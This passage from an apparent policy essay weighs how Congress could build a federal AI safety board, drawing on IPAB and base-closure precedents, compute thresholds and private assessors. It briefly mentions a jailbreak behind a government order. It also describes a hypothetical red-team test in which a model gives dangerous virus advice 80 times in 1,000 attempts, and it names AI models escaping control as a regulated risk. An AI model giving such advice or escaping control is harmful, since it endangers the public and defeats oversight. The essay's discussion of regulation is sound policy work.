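Congress could instead displace state laws only while the board has enough members to vote and an up-to-date standard in force. If the board stopped working, California's and New York's laws would apply again, and companies would want it restored. This would create uncertainty for developers, who might have to switch rules mid-project. Senators who prefer strict state laws might also block nominees so that those laws apply again.

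### What would set the process off?

AI has no equivalent of the growth figures that would have triggered IPAB's cuts. The June order against Anthropic was based on one jailbreak, and the company and the government disagreed about whether that jailbreak mattered.

Many laws and bills decide which AI models to cover by how much computation went into training them, because computation is easy to count. Ball explains that as computers improve, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models and starts to burden smaller companies. It can also miss dangerous models. When developers began to get better results by giving models extra training in reasoning, some of these models were clearly among the best in the world yet fell below thresholds written for older methods.

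He also estimates that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to build today would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. A trigger based on spending would stop covering it long before it became harmless.

Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models. A regulator could then look at everything a frontier developer does, including the models it uses only internally and the security of its computers. This fits how developers work, since they now change their models almost weekly. But somebody still has to decide which companies the rules cover, and when one of them has done something dangerous enough to justify stopping it.

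A board could use several triggers, such as a failed safety test, a serious incident or a large jump in what a model can do. It would miss fewer dangers but have more discretion, and legislators like Cruz already think these boards have too much. Congress could reduce that worry by letting a trigger start only an investigation and requiring a separate vote before the board imposed anything.

### An illustration: a standard that takes effect in 60 days

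The example here is an imaginary AI Standards Board, which no current bill would create in exactly this form. It has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and it needs three votes to act. It sits in the Commerce Department, is funded by an industry levy, and can deal only with biological weapons and models that escape control. Its standards take effect after 60 days unless Congress passes a law to block them. Because the Supreme Court has banned the legislative veto, the president must sign that law or two-thirds of each chamber must override his veto.

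The board's testers try 1,000 times to get a new model to give dangerous advice about a virus, and they succeed 80 times. The board proposes that no developer may release a model that gives such advice more than 5 times in 1,000 attempts.

| Stage | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test | Testers examine the model | The developer, by delaying access or disputing the method |
| 2. Trigger | The board decides the result is serious enough to act on | Board members, if they fear a backlash |
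| 3. Vote | Three members approve a standard | The president, by firing members; the Senate, by not confirming new ones |
| 4. Waiting period | Congress has 60 days to object | Majorities in both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers |
| 5. Start date | The standard becomes binding | A court, by suspending it |
| 6. Inspection | Staff test other developers' models | Congress, by limiting the levy or the staff |
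| 7. Enforcement | The board orders a developer not to release a model | The president, by replacing the members; a court, on appeal |

Even if the standard had a 90 percent chance of passing each of the seven stages, and the stages were independent, it would have about a 48 percent chance of passing them all. In practice the stages would not be independent, because a president who opposed the standard could interfere at several of them.

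The 60-day rule protects the standard from Congress fairly well. In the Congress that meets in January, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to their 44. If Trump wanted to sign an objection, Republicans would need about 45 House Democrats to join them, which is possible, since 76 House Democrats voted to repeal IPAB. In the Senate, they would need 16 Democrats to end debate, or 6 if a fast-track procedure allowed a simple majority and the vice president broke the tie. If the president supported the standard, opponents would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto.

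The rule gives the standard almost no protection from the president. He could fire three members on day 59, or threaten to, and the remaining members might withdraw the proposal. Congress could partly fix this by letting a standard take effect even if the board loses its quorum during the waiting period. But it could not stop the president from choosing new members who would later repeal the standard.

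A standard could also take effect while Congress is away. In 2026 the House planned to leave after the week of September 14 and return after the November election. A standard sent to Congress on September 18 would have taken effect on November 17, with the House away for most of that time. Legislators would reasonably call that a trick. The base closure law avoided this problem by not counting long recesses toward the review period, but the same rule for AI could extend the review from two months to four, while the developer changed its model many times. A standard should therefore apply to any model that fails the test, so that a developer cannot avoid it by making a small update.

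Major federal rules normally have to wait 60 days before taking effect under the Congressional Review Act. A new law would give an AI safety body's standards much more protection if, like IPAB's law, it made Congress replace whatever it canceled. But nobody could certify that a replacement standard was as safe as the original, the way an actuary could certify that a substitute for IPAB's plan saved as much money.

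Even the number 5 is open to argument. Someone who tried 200 times against a model that barely met the standard would have about a 63 percent chance of getting dangerous advice at least once, if the attempts were independent. The board might accept this because most people would give up or get caught. That decision would be a judgment about risk as well as a technical finding, and members of Congress would be right to want a say in it.

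### Which protections would help most?

The narrow mandate looks most valuable because it makes the board less threatening to legislators and easier to defend in court, and leaves companies fewer decisions to fight over. The default rule and the link to state law seem next most valuable, because they have few drawbacks while the board is working and give companies a reason to keep it working.

An industry levy is worth having for a government board, which would otherwise depend on Congress for money every year. It is riskier for a private board, because the industry would supply the money, much of the expertise and some of the directors. If Congress wants a private board, it should probably accept more supervision than the board's designers would like, even though this gives the president influence again. Naming the first members achieves much less, since it helps only once and may be illegal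 for the boards that need it most. All-or-nothing votes also do little, though they are easy to adopt.

Hoefer suggests that any mandatory private regulator should expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This would force legislators to check whether the regulator had become a cartel for the largest labs. But it would also let opponents end the regulator by doing nothing, which is how base closures ended. A compulsory review after five years would give Congress most of the same information without that risk.

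### How AI differs from Medicare prices

An AI board would start with much more public support than IPAB, which had hardly any. In an NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Voters also approved more than 30 local measures to restrict data centers. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters on this subject more than they fear the industry's money.

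But these voters do not necessarily want an expert board just because they worry about AI. Some were thinking about electricity bills or jobs, which a safety board could not help with. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Hashim also doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Public support might help Congress create a board, then fade if a few years passed without a disaster.

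Unlike in the fight over Medicare, some AI companies want rules too. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. WLRN reports that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

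AI companies may have a good reason to support a binding safety board. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, so it might welcome a rule that slows everybody. A binding board would also make each company's promise to slow down more credible to the others. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have played down the danger, and it is easier for a company to support regulation in general than a particular order that delays its own product.

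AI findings are also harder to share. Medicare's actuary published the figures behind each decision, but a full report on how a model helped design a biological weapon could help somebody build one. The government has already decided to keep some of its tests classified. A board could show the details to a few members of Congress with security clearance, as intelligence agencies do. Their colleagues would have to vote on a standard without seeing the evidence for it, and the public could not tell whether the board was exaggerating. Independent experts with clearance could check the board's work, provided neither the labs nor the White House chose them.

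### The case against a central regulator

Ball, who wrote his paper as a fellow at Fathom and two other policy organizations, thinks Congress should not create a central government regulator for AI. He worries less about AI companies capturing it than about other professions and industries capturing it. Advanced AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who are among the most powerful lobbies in the country. A central regulator would give all of them one place to ask for restrictions. Lawyers, for example, might demand that a licensed lawyer check any legal advice from an AI model. Ball argues that legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of passing them to a supposedly technical agency.

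He also makes practical objections. Governments adopt new technology slowly, and a regulator that can't use advanced AI will struggle to oversee it. Companies may hesitate to share secrets with an agency that could use them in an investigation. Nobody knows the best way to test AI, so giving one agency a monopoly on testing would make oversight depend entirely on its methods.

Under Ball's alternative, the government would license several private bodies, and developers could choose whether to sign up with one. A developer that met its chosen body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. The private bodies would compete on price and methods, and the government could license as many as it liked.

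His argument about lobbying is strongest against a regulator with power over every use of AI. Lawyers who wanted less competition would gain little from a board that could consider only biological weapons and loss of control. He also concedes that the American and British testing institutes have managed to hire good people, so slow government hiring can be overcome.

The voluntary part of Ball's proposal is harder to defend. Protection from lawsuits is worth most to a company that expects to be sued, so developers have little reason to join if courts rarely hold them responsible for what their customers do. A reckless company could also stay out, and it might be the one most likely to cause a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act keeps Ball's competing private assessors but would require the largest developers to use one.

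Hatheway's argument is relevant to Ball's, though she doesn't respond to him directly. She wants testing that is independent of the industry and points out how little exists. Private companies own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs take jobs in industry. Even METR, a respected nonprofit that tests frontier models, depends on the labs for access and uses computing credits that some of them provide, and private assessors would be in the same position.

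She proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and money from both government and philanthropy. This would reduce the risk that Ball sees in relying on one tester, but somebody would still need to act on the institutes' findings. Several competing testers could work with a single public body that has the power to stop a release, which would probably be better than having either alone.

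### What the incoming Congress can do

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they cannot pass much alone. They will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a Trump veto. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election, and that an AI bill would have a better chance as part of a must-pass spending or defense bill. IPAB's opponents repealed it through a budget bill, so Congress could also use one to repeal an AI board created this way.

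Democrats also disagree among themselves. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards from NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Others want to license AI companies with a federal charter, as the government does with banks, or to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Irwin and colleagues predict in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that the pressure to show results by 2028 will worsen these divisions. Democrats are more united on state law. They mostly want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, which makes a bill less attractive to Cruz and the companies.

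Oversight is easier than legislation because committees can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours. Such efforts could produce public evidence about which standards are needed, though they would not create a binding standard.

Democrats also have reason to be wary of their own proposals, because any government board they create in 2027 would answer to Trump, who could fire its members. Some Democrats turned against IPAB in 2017 partly because Trump's health secretary would have had its powers. Democrats could instead rely more on judges, states or private assessors, which he controls less.

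Congress could also pass the law now and delay the board's strongest powers until January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Neither party knows who will be president then, so each would have a reason to write rules it would accept under a president from the other party. Similar uncertainty probably helped Congress pass the first base closure law. But AI can change a lot in two years, so Congress would still need a weaker or temporary arrangement until then.
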